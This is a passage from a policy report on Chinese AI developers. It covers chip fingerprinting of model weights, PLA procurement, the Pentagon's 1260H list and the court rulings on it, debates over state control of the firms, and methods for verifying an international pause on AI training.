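Developers could prevent the test from working in future by keeping their weights private and selling access over the internet, which China's draft export controls would leave unrestricted. They could also keep publishing weights but hide the fingerprint, for instance by creating the starting values on a Hopper chip before training on Blackwells. That would take very little time, and the finished model would be just as good.

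Now that developers know about the method, a Hopper match will be weaker evidence for models they start training after November 2026. A Blackwell match will still be some evidence, because a Chinese company has little reason to fake one. The method will still work on models already published, since people all over the world have copies that no company can recall.

A cooperating company could let an inspector run DePue's test on unreleased weights at the company's own site, without handing over a copy. It could also save the seed and starting values of each new model so that the inspector would not have to search for them. The inspector would still need some way to know that the company had shown every model.

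Inspectors might also learn about chips from what a model produces. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance* reports experiments that ran models on dozens of combinations of hardware and software. In nearly all cases, repeating a run with the same settings gave exactly the same numbers, while some changes to the settings altered the numbers in small, consistent ways. An inspector who could rerun the model might use those differences to check which chips had produced an answer. This would identify the chips that run the model for its users, which may differ from the ones that trained it.

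## Military ties and the Pentagon's list

It may be possible to tell from a model's weights which chips were used to train it, but not who uses it afterwards. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use Chinese AI models. The US Defense Department has labelled Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as Chinese military companies. There is good public evidence that military units use models anyone can download, but much less evidence that the developers knowingly help them. In August 2026, American courts found fault with three of the Pentagon's labels within eleven days.

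### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and resources between civilian organizations and the armed forces. Earlier leaders pursued versions of the idea for decades, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 the party set up a central commission for it, chaired by Xi. Officials now use the term less often, but the policy continues under other names.

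Some of China's ordinary economic agencies also have military duties. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regulates civilian electronics and also oversees defence research and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that specialise in military technology. The planning agency that unwound Manus's sale to Meta also helps plan the economy for wartime. A company that accepts a tax break from such an agency therefore has some link to military planning, and American courts have had to decide how much that link proves.

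Analysts disagree about how well the policy works. In 2020 the US State Department described it as a drive to remove barriers between China's civilian and military sectors. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai replied in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that American officials often mistook Beijing's ambitions for accomplishments, and that bureaucracy and the entrenched state arms makers still kept many private companies out.

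Contract records provide a partial test. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", which reported no state ownership.

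These vendors won 764 contracts, according to Army Recognition, a defence news site. The 1,222 organisations outside the group of 338 won one contract each. If every notice had a single winner, the 338 won the remaining 1,635, and the nontraditional vendors' share of those was

764 / 1,635 ≈ 47 per cent.

Private companies averaged about three contracts each, compared with about ten for state companies and research institutes. State conglomerates also still led in contract value. Private companies have entered the military market in large numbers, as the policy intended, but the state arms makers that Kania and Laskai described have kept most of the money.

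The PLA also seems to rely more on attracting civilian companies than on forcing them to help. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a later study of thousands of procurement documents found that subsidies and tax incentives encouraged companies to adapt their products for military use. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, but the government would have less need to offer these incentives if it relied on compulsion.

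An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), identified 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. Only 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers were on American export-control or sanctions lists at the time. The two studies selected their records differently, so the later study's larger number doesn't measure growth. Both miss secret contracts, which probably include some of the most important ones.

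### How a model reaches the army

A contract notice names the seller, which may not be the company that built the model. That company's involvement in the military's use of the model can range from none to full cooperation.

| What happens | Does the developer take part? | What outsiders might find |
|---|---|---|
| A military unit downloads an open model | No | An announcement or research paper |
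| A reseller wins a contract to install the model | Not necessarily | A notice naming the reseller |
| The developer wins the contract | Yes | A notice naming the developer |
| The developer's staff do research with a military institute | Yes | A joint paper |

Downloads are the easiest ties to document and the weakest evidence about the developer. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA hospital had installed a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 to suggest treatments. That version is one of Meta's Llama models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Reuters had reported in November 2024 that PLA researchers used another Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence, even though Meta's licence prohibited military use.

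DeepSeek's licence for the original V3 also barred military use. A month later the company released R1 under a standard open-source licence with no such restriction. Many developers use that licence for convenience, so the change is at most a small clue to DeepSeek's attitude to military use.

Resellers handle some of the larger installations. 100 Trust, a private company in Taiyuan, has clearance for classified projects and has won some of the PLA's biggest contracts for integrating DeepSeek models. It was also banned from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. Because DeepSeek gives its weights away, 100 Trust could do this work without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. It could also be paying DeepSeek for technical support, which the award notices might not mention.

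Research papers can mislead too. In January 2024, Baidu's shares fell more than 11 per cent in Hong Kong after a report that a PLA university had tested a military AI system on Baidu's chatbot, Ernie. Baidu said it had no partnership with the university, whose researchers could have used the public version. A paper co-written by Baidu employees would have been much stronger evidence of a partnership.

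### The accusations against DeepSeek and Alibaba

In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not independently verify the records, and DeepSeek did not respond.

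The 150 mentions are weaker evidence than they seem. A notice might mention the company because the PLA wants a computer that can run DeepSeek's models, and any reseller could supply one. The claim about technology services is more serious, because it would mean DeepSeek's own staff had helped. A contract or an invoice could prove it, but the official published neither.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that went further, accusing Alibaba of giving technical support to Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. The memo also said that Alibaba had given the authorities customer data and that its employees had told the PLA about software flaws that the makers had not yet fixed. The newspaper could not verify these claims either. Alibaba called them completely false and suggested that someone wanted to undermine a recent trade deal.

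The memo reportedly drew on declassified intelligence, so the government may well know more than it has shown. Outsiders are also less able to check a claim about Alibaba than one about DeepSeek, because Alibaba runs a large cloud business. If the PLA rented computing from it under another name, the records would be on Alibaba's own servers.

Based on public evidence, the PLA almost certainly uses DeepSeek's open models, but it is unproven whether DeepSeek helps it do so. Alibaba is accused of giving much more direct help, though outsiders have less evidence to examine.

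### Nvidia chips at blacklisted universities

Chinese public universities publish many of their purchases. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the Seven Sons, does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The United States put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2001. In *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found that the university had bought or rented restricted chips several times that year.

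| University | What it obtained in 2026 | Price in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Two H200s for its management school | 874,700 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Two seven-month rentals of servers with eight H200s each | 441,700 and 441,000 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Use of at least 24 A100s for engineering simulations | 375,000 |
| Beihang, another of the Seven Sons | Four A800s | 489,000 |
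| Shenzhen University | Three H100s | 769,800 |

The suppliers were little-known Chinese companies, and the records gave hardly any information about where the chips came from. The two H200s could have entered China under an American licence and then been resold, or they could have been smuggled in. Exporters normally can't get a licence to supply a university on the Entity List.

The blacklist doesn't seem to have made renting expensive. If each H200 contract covered one server running day and night for seven months, the university paid about

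441,700 / (8 × 5,110) ≈ 11 yuan

per chip-hour, or roughly US$1.50. Another supplier offered the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences H800s for 10 yuan an hour. Moonshot's alleged rental in Qingyang, by contrast, was far above American prices, though that was for much newer chips.

The chips in Northwestern Polytechnical's purchase and five rentals have a combined peak speed equal to only about 31 H100s. Even using them all at once, the university would have needed about ten years for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The H200 contracts were for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which suggests that the university was adapting existing models. It could do that with a downloaded open model and a few good chips.

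CNN found a similar pattern over a longer period. At least six blacklisted universities reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, and two with known military ties had done so in the last few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

These records show more about a military-linked university's chips than outsiders can learn about DeepSeek's, because public bodies, unlike private companies, have to publish their purchases. The university may still buy chips for secret work without announcing them.

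### The Section 1260H list

Section 1260H of a 2021 law requires the US Defense Department to name "Chinese military companies" every year, in what is known as the 1260H list. A company belongs on the list if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States, does commercial business such as manufacturing or services, and has one of two kinds of link to the Chinese state.

The company may be owned or controlled by, affiliated with, or acting for the PLA or certain other government bodies. Otherwise it must be a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". The law gives several ways to meet that description, including:

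- knowingly receiving government assistance through science and technology programmes linked to military industrial planning
- affiliation with the industry ministry
- location in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, or affiliation with one
- selection by the government as a "Single Champion", a title for leading manufacturers.

A company can meet some of these tests without selling anything to the PLA. Congress widened the definition in December 2024 to include affiliation with the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which manages the central government's companies. WireScreen traced a 1.3 per cent stake in Moonshot's Beijing company to that commission. If the Pentagon treated such a small indirect stake as affiliation, the list could cover a large part of Chinese business.

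#### Alibaba and Baidu join the list

On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added 17 companies, and 48 subsidiaries of companies already listed, to its 1260H list, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The 17 included Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had posted a similar list in February and withdrawn it within minutes without explaining why. Tencent had been on the list since 2025.

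Herald Business, a South Korean news outlet, reported that the Pentagon's stated grounds were ties to the state-assets commission or the industry ministry. It described both Alibaba and Baidu as military-civil fusion contributors. These grounds concern ties to civilian agencies and are much milder than the charges in the White House memo. The Pentagon may have kept its best evidence secret, or it may have chosen the grounds easiest to defend in court.

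Both companies rejected the designation, according to MLex's *China pushes back as US military-company list expands to Alibaba, Baidu, NIO* (2026).

#### What a listing does

The list began as a way to embarrass companies, and Congress has since attached penalties to it.

| In force from | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Before June 2026 | Listed companies cannot get contracts, grants or loans from the Department of Homeland Security, or certain support from the Department of Energy |
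| 30 June 2026 | The Pentagon cannot sign or renew contracts with listed companies or companies they control |
| End of June 2026 | The Pentagon cannot work with companies whose lobbyists also represent listed companies |
| 30 June 2027 | The Pentagon cannot buy listed companies' goods and services through others, though components inside larger products are exempt |

None of this stops Americans from using Qwen or buying Alibaba's shares. A separate Treasury list bars Americans from trading the securities of companies on it, and the president must report to Congress on whether any companies on the Pentagon's list qualify for it. If Alibaba qualified, it might have to leave the New York exchange. Outsiders could then lose its SEC filings as a source, although it would still have to publish accounts in Hong Kong.

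The lobbying rule had the quickest effect. Alibaba dismissed dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the June listing, according to a source quoted in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

### What American courts have accepted

Judges in these cases ask whether the government had "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. This standard is low enough that a company can lose even if the judge thinks the Pentagon was probably wrong. So when a court upholds a listing, it isn't finding that the company helps the PLA.

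#### Xiaomi

The phone maker Xiaomi won the first important case in March 2021, a challenge to its listing under an older law. The Pentagon had based the listing on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received for service to "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award and that 5G and AI were ordinary business for an electronics company. He read affiliation with the military to mean something close to common ownership or control. The Pentagon agreed in May to drop Xiaomi from the list.

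Congress has since made the Pentagon's job easier by adding more ways for a company to qualify.

#### DJI

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, lost its district court lawsuit over the Pentagon's list in September 2025. Judge Paul Friedman cited the use of modified DJI drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and said it was irrelevant whether DJI's policies prohibited military use, according to Ha (2025), in *DJI loses lawsuit over classification as Chinese military company*. He rejected the Pentagon's claim that the Communist Party indirectly owned DJI, which the court could not confirm, according to *DJI sues the FCC for “carelessly” restricting its drones*.

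If other judges followed Friedman's reasoning, a ban on military use in an AI model's licence would give the developer little protection.

On 14 August 2026, an appeals court partly reversed the decision. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) divided the Pentagon's case into two questions.

The first was whether DJI knowingly received government assistance through a programme linked to military planning. China's planning agency had named DJI a National Enterprise Technology Center, one of 1,636 companies with that status. A news article in the record described the benefits, including tax breaks and local subsidies of 5 million to 15 million yuan, but did not state outright that DJI had received them. Garcia held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had received them, and gave no weight to a denial from DJI's lawyers.

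DJI objected that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status but were not on the Pentagon's list. Garcia rejected this as a legal argument, because the Pentagon had never considered those companies and didn't have to investigate everyone at once. But the comparison is a good reason to treat the status as weak evidence that a company is arming China, since 1,636 companies hold it, possibly including German and Japanese carmakers.

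The second question was whether DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out every word of its explanation except the heading, and Friedman had upheld the finding using evidence from elsewhere in the file. The appeals court ruled that judges can't supply reasons for an agency in this way, and sent the question back to the district court, which may now read the secret version. DJI remains on the list while the case continues.

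Both sides agreed that the law requires proof of a contribution as well as assistance, so the appeals court assumed that it does. If a later court decides otherwise, status as a technology centre might be enough by itself.

#### Hesai and WuXi

Hesai makes lidar sensors, which measure distances with light, mostly for cars. On 18 August the same appeals court ruled that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's constitutional right to due process. Garcia (2026) wrote in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before finalising a listing. The court did not decide whether the evidence was good enough, and it left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure.

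The Pentagon had argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties by moving assets or concealing their owners. Garcia found no explanation of how this would happen at Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. The argument might be stronger against a private company with an offshore parent, such as Moonshot.

WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company, had the most success in challenging its listing. On 7 August Chief Judge James Boasberg temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing it. He found factual defects in all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

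#### Alibaba's case

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in San Jose, California, in June 2026, arguing that its designation as a "Chinese military company" had no basis in fact or law and that the Pentagon had not followed a fair process (Jamaica Gleaner, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026). Alibaba says in its complaint that no board member has a military affiliation and that it does not build its products for defence or intelligence (Daily Sabah, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, 2026).

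On 5 July, Judge Eumi Lee temporarily barred the Pentagon from applying the lobbying rule to Alibaba, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba won a longer-lasting injunction on 26 October. As Baptista and Chen explain, the order lets Alibaba hire lobbyists who also represent defence contractors, but does not remove it from the list.

Nobody has yet ruled on whether Alibaba meets the definition. The Hesai decision supports Alibaba's complaint about unfair process, but that decision came from a court in Washington, DC, and doesn't bind judges in California. If the case continues, Alibaba may get to see the Pentagon's unclassified evidence, and some of it could become public in court filings.

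### The Entity List

Unlike the Commerce Department's Entity List, the Pentagon's list doesn't restrict exports, though news reports sometimes call both a "blacklist". Anyone who wants to send controlled American technology to an organisation on the Entity List needs a licence, which officials usually refuse.

| Organisation | Entity List | Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Since January 2025 | Not among the June 2026 additions |
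| Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute | Since March 2025 | Not among the June 2026 additions |
| Cambricon | Since 2022 | Not among the June 2026 additions |
| Alibaba | No | Since June 2026 |
| Tencent | No | Since 2025 |

When the Commerce Department listed Zhipu, it accused the company of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department gives a short reason for each listing and rarely publishes the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether Zhipu worked for the PLA or only did research that the PLA might find useful.

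The difference between the lists explains an apparent contradiction in American policy. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 75,000 advanced chips for Alibaba. Four weeks later the Pentagon declared Alibaba a Chinese military company, but this did not cancel the approvals. Based on public evidence, Zhipu has much less military significance than Alibaba, yet it faces far tighter limits on buying from the United States.

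American AI companies work openly for their own armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to US$200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Nobody has publicly documented the PLA contracting directly with DeepSeek or Moonshot. Part of the difference may be that the Pentagon announces such deals, while the PLA can keep them secret.

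## Companies or state programs

Analysts who agree on most of the facts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba disagree about what kind of organisations they are. Some treat them as companies because founders or managers control them and they compete for customers. Others treat them as arms of the state because the party can command them whenever it chooses. A third group does not put them in either category and assesses votes, money, chips and other attributes separately.

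### Competing for customers

Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces drive China's AI rise as much as state direction does. China has about 5,100 AI firms, and the leading ones keep undercutting each other on price. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 per cent cut for V4-Pro. The companies also hire away each other's researchers, sometimes for millions. More than thirty provincial governments back their own favourites, and in its AI plan Anhui justifies its spending by citing competition with other regions rather than Beijing's priorities.

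A government running a single AI program would have little reason to let its parts bankrupt one another or do the same work a dozen times. More companies are also still entering the field. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported in October 2026 that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry were building their own language models, and compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

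But competition may show only how firms behave while the government leaves them alone. American carmakers were fierce rivals until February 1942, when the US government halted civilian car production and had them build tanks and aircraft instead. Lin accepts that the Chinese government has the legal means to compel Chinese firms.

On the other hand, what happened to the carmakers was obvious. If Beijing took over the AI companies, their prices, products and publications would probably change, and customers and rivals would notice. An observer who treats them as companies would therefore get some warning if they became state programs. The warning might come late, because a company could keep selling its old models while its best researchers worked on something else.

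### Answering to the party

The US Defense Department acted on the second view when it listed Alibaba as a Chinese military company. The best argument for that view is in *Party-state capitalism in China* (2021), by the political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, though it stops short of the full conclusion. The paper argues that the Communist Party now puts its own political survival ahead of economic development and uses its power to discipline private business.

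Their later article, *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), dates the change to around 2010, after the global financial crisis. The party expanded its authority inside firms, invested in them through state-led funds, and set political "red lines" for business people. It became hard to say where the party-state ended and a firm began, regardless of who owned it. Pearson and colleagues write that foreign governments have come to see Chinese firms as part of China's security capabilities, "sometimes accurately". They add that the change mostly affects large companies in strategic industries, a description that fits the leading AI developers.

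The best recent evidence concerns travel restrictions, which can apply even to a founder who holds nearly every vote in a company. Since early 2026 officials have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). By late September some executives' spouses and children also needed Beijing's permission to leave, even for short trips. Two weeks earlier the government had imposed exit bans on people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

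Officials were steering private firms without clear legal authority long before that. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) describes how the planning agency summoned cooking-oil producers in 2010 and ordered them to freeze prices for four months. The agency had no formal control over those prices, but the producers complied.

Milhaupt and Zheng also found that the founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private firms had belonged to party-state organisations such as People's Congresses. These organisations have little power, so membership is better evidence that a founder wants good relations with the party than that he takes its orders. In AI the formal ties look thinner. WireScreen counted seven known party members on a list of 52 leading figures, and only one was a chief executive. The two counts measure different things, though, because people outside the party can sit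 in People's Congresses.

Companies don't always obey Beijing, even when it has the power to command them. In March 2010 the central government's agency for state-owned companies ordered 78 of them to leave the property business. Almost three years later fewer than a quarter had done so, and many of the others had expanded. Beijing might also struggle to control companies it doesn't own.

Supporters of the second view can reply that the party has tightened its control since Xi Jinping took over in late 2012, and that a handful of AI developers are easier to watch than 78 conglomerates. Both points are fair, but controlling house prices was also one of Beijing's top priorities in 2010.

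A more recent case suggests that officials still have trouble knowing what the AI companies do. In September 2026, the internet regulator was reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's model Claude. If the report is right, officials did not know what two of the country's leading developers were doing with Chinese users' data.

### Judging each attribute separately

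The law professors Milhaupt and Zheng conclude that the Chinese state has less control over the firms it owns, and more control over private ones, than the shareholdings suggest. They attribute this to what they call capture. Large firms of both kinds succeed by winning favours from the state, such as cheap loans or protection from competitors, and in return they advance its goals. The carmaker Geely, for example, is private, but in 2011 it received US$141 million in subsidies, equal to more than half of its net profit. The state and the firms influence each other in such a relationship, as they did when AI companies negotiated over the draft export controls.

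WireScreen would replace "private or state-owned?" with narrower questions: who has the economic interest, who has the voting rights, which legal entity the stake is in, and who stands behind the registered shareholder. These are better questions, but all four are about ownership, which Milhaupt and Zheng think is a poor guide to how Chinese firms relate to the state. An observer also needs to ask what a government can demand from a firm in which it has no stake.

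In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) describes a different division of work, summed up in an official slogan: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans power stations together with data centres, steers computing to western provinces, guarantees demand for Chinese chips and trains the engineers. Companies then compete using these resources, an arrangement Yu calls "managed pluralism". On this account, China does have a state AI program, but it supplies electricity, buildings and chips, while companies build the models.

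Looking at a company's attributes one by one shows which evidence would still be valid after a state takeover. In a crisis, the power to give the final order could override every other attribute, though an order can't change everything at the same speed. Beijing could replace a company's directors in a day, but it couldn't recall weights that people have already downloaded or produce 10,000 more chips.

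| | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Liang, up to 99.6%; state AI fund, 0.39% | Yang owns 51.8% of the Beijing company; offshore votes unknown | Senior managers nominate most directors |
| Money | State investors own about 5% | Government bodies own 18.1% of the Beijing company, by WireScreen's calculation | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong; any state stake is probably small |
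| Legal duties | Chinese security, content and export rules | The same | The same, plus American and Hong Kong securities law |
| Disclosure | Papers and weights; no accounts | Papers and weights; no accounts | Audited accounts; some weights |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s for V3; later Blackwells, number unknown | Total unknown; reportedly about 20,000 through Alibaba | More than 100,000 of its own design; Nvidia total unknown |
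| Military work | The army uses its open models; direct help unproven | No direct contract publicly documented | On the Pentagon's list; denies direct help |

Public money, secrecy and military work don't go together in this table, although they normally would in a state program. Moonshot has the largest traced public stake and the least evidence of military work, while Alibaba discloses the most and faces the most serious accusations. Three firms are too few to prove a pattern, but enough to show that one attribute is a poor guide to the others.

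The votes support treating all three firms as companies. The legal duties support treating them as state programs, but these duties are nearly identical for all three, and many also apply to Chinese companies outside AI. They show that Beijing could take control of any of the three, but not which, if any, it has taken control of. For every firm, the number of chips is among the hardest facts to establish.

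### The forecast that China would centralise

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the race to build superhuman AI (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They predicted that China would soon merge its AI developers, which would settle whether to treat them as state programs. In the scenario, China's leader decides in mid-2026 to nationalise AI research, and the best researchers gradually join a collective led by "DeepCent", a fictional company that stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others.

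| The scenario, from mid-2026 | The public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies start sharing what they know at once, and model weights by the end of the year | Companies publish many weights openly; no sign of a compulsory exchange |
| The best researchers merge into one collective within about a year | No merger, and more companies are building models |
| Almost half of China's AI computing power works for the collective | Separate companies buy and rent their own chips |
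| More than 80 per cent of new chips go to a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant | No such zone publicly known; several internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each |
| Researchers eventually move to guarded housing | Travel restrictions, but researchers stay with their employers |

In the summer of 2026, officials' talks with developers about export limits also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October, DeepSeek was still raising money as a company does. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) describes the round as one of the largest private funding rounds of any AI company in the world.

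The forecast hasn't failed completely, since the scenario gives the merger until about mid-2027, and no one has tested it properly. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) called China "noticeably absent" from events so far and lowered its estimate of China's importance, but it was written in April, before the date of the forecast. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has graded only the predictions for 2025, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

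China could also have centralised in secret, as FutureSearch mentions. Researchers could exchange ideas without outsiders noticing, but Beijing would find it much harder to secretly send four fifths of all new chips to one site while the companies that had ordered them kept releasing models and cutting prices.

Chinese governments have tried to force mergers before, with mixed results. In 2009 the province of Shandong pushed Rizhao Steel, a private company, into a deal that gave a state-owned rival 67 per cent of it, despite fierce resistance from its owner. The following year Beijing planned to fold about two dozen smaller state companies into one holding company. They fought the plan, and a year after the holding company was created, it had acquired only one of them. Both cases, described by Milhaupt and Zheng, suggest that Beijing could force one AI developer into a merger more easily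 than it could force fifteen.

The scenario was much more accurate about the amount of computing power. It put China's total at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in mid-2025 and 3 million a year later, which implies about 2.1 million at the end of 2025. Outsiders can account for chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s by then. The total would be 2.2 million if smuggled and rented chips made up 45 per cent of it. Part of the match is luck, because the scenario counts each Huawei 910C as 0.4 of an H100, about half of Epoch AI's ratio.

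A state program could also develop alongside the companies instead of absorbing them. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in Wuhan that involves the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone. The project's researchers are testing a different route to artificial general intelligence by combining large models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. The project attracted no attention abroad, and someone who watched only the famous start-ups would have missed it. CSET thinks it could matter far more than DeepSeek's early work, which is a bold judgement about an unproven method.

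### Who is asking

Whether a firm counts as part of the state depends on what the observer needs to decide, and sometimes the firm wants to be counted as part of it. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices. The makers replied that their government had forced them to, and China's commerce ministry, unusually, told the court the same. In 2011 a federal judge in New York rejected this defence because the written rules did not require price-fixing. Milhaupt and Zheng thought the judge had overlooked how often Chinese officials act without written rules. In 2021 an appeals court ended the case after concluding that Chinese law had required the companies to fix prices.

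Alibaba argues the opposite about the Pentagon's list, where a link to the state would hurt it. Both Alibaba and the vitamin makers may be telling the truth, since officials can dictate vitamin prices without having any role in a cloud business.

Investors in DeepSeek mostly need to know who votes and who gets the profits, so they can treat it as a company. An American official who licenses chip exports has to consider who might use a chip five years from now, and Beijing could requisition it by then. That official has good reason to lean towards treating the buyer as a state program, even if the buyer is honest.

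### Checking a promise to slow down

Whether an observer checking a slowdown should treat Chinese AI companies as state programs depends on the step of the check. Suppose the United States and China agreed that for one year nobody would train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

#### Who could make the promise

Liang has the votes to commit DeepSeek to a halt, but he can't commit Moonshot or Alibaba, and either would gladly take his customers. The price wars Lin describes make a voluntary halt by all the leading developers unlikely to last. Only the central government could make that commitment for every Chinese developer, and the US government would have to do the same for American developers, which are just as competitive.

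Anyone who treated the firms purely as companies would therefore negotiate with the wrong people. Founders could still help by giving inspectors access to their data centres, but their promises could not replace the government's.

#### Who could enforce it

No Chinese agency has publicly ordered a halt to training, so the best available evidence is how firms have responded to other orders. The cooking-oil producers obeyed a price freeze that lasted four months, and any shopper could have noticed cheating. The state companies that ignored the property order would have had to give up a profitable business for good, and they could delay with outsiders noticing little. A halt to training would be temporary, like the price freeze. In other ways it looks more like the property order, because a large training run is valuable and hard to see.

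ChinaTechNews notes that the proposed export list covers computing clusters as well as models, but the list would not apply to a model that never leaves China. Beijing's most practical method might be to work through the infrastructure Yu describes. Officials who plan power supply and computing hubs could require large data centres to report what they run, and cut off those that refuse. They could not do this to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, where the host government would have to enforce the limit.

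#### What outsiders could verify

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors must check both that the computing a country declares follows the rules and that the country is not doing large-scale undeclared computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. The paper proposes six ways to check, each of which could eventually work on its own.

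| Method | How ready it is | A difficulty in China |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Needs more secure chips than today's | Both countries would have to trust chips from Nvidia and Huawei |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Mostly unbuilt, but could fit existing machines | Inspectors need access to each data centre |
| Sensors such as power meters | Technical problems remain | The same, plus a secure place to analyse the results |
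| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Could start soon | AI staff may need permission to leave the country |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | Staff may fear for their families |
| Spying | Already in use | Other countries can't check the findings |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as useful supplements to these six methods, but less reliable than any of them. Most of what outsiders now know about Chinese developers comes from such sources. That information could help an inspector decide where to look but not confirm that a country was keeping its promise.

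The travel restrictions are a particular problem because the verification methods closest to being ready all depend on people talking. An engineer who can't leave China, or whose children can't, takes a much greater risk by reporting a secret project. Beijing may have introduced the restrictions to protect commercial secrets, but they would still make a Chinese promise harder to verify.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of searching for hidden buildings. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips there, visit declared data centres and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. This would require permission but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to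 watch fairly small sites too.

After finding the chips, inspectors would check how their owners had used them. At 400 trillion useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for an H200, a banned run would take at least

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours.

A data centre with 10,000 H200s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Its operator would have to account for at least 14.7 million of them, or 68 per cent, to prove that no such run had taken place there. If ten data centres of that size could work together, their operators would have to account for about 97 per cent of the combined chip-hours, because small gaps at each site could add up to one banned run. The requirement would be stricter still over the full year.

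Scher and Thiergart also suggest a way for companies to keep serving customers during a slowdown. Inspectors could arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions, but it couldn't exchange data fast enough to join a large training run efficiently. Companies that depend on sales would accept this much more readily than switching their machines off.

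This accounting fails if the list of chips is incomplete. Nvidia's auditors at first could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. DePue's best estimate is that Kimi K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 chips to train, so 50,000 would be enough for about 17 to 25 such runs at once.

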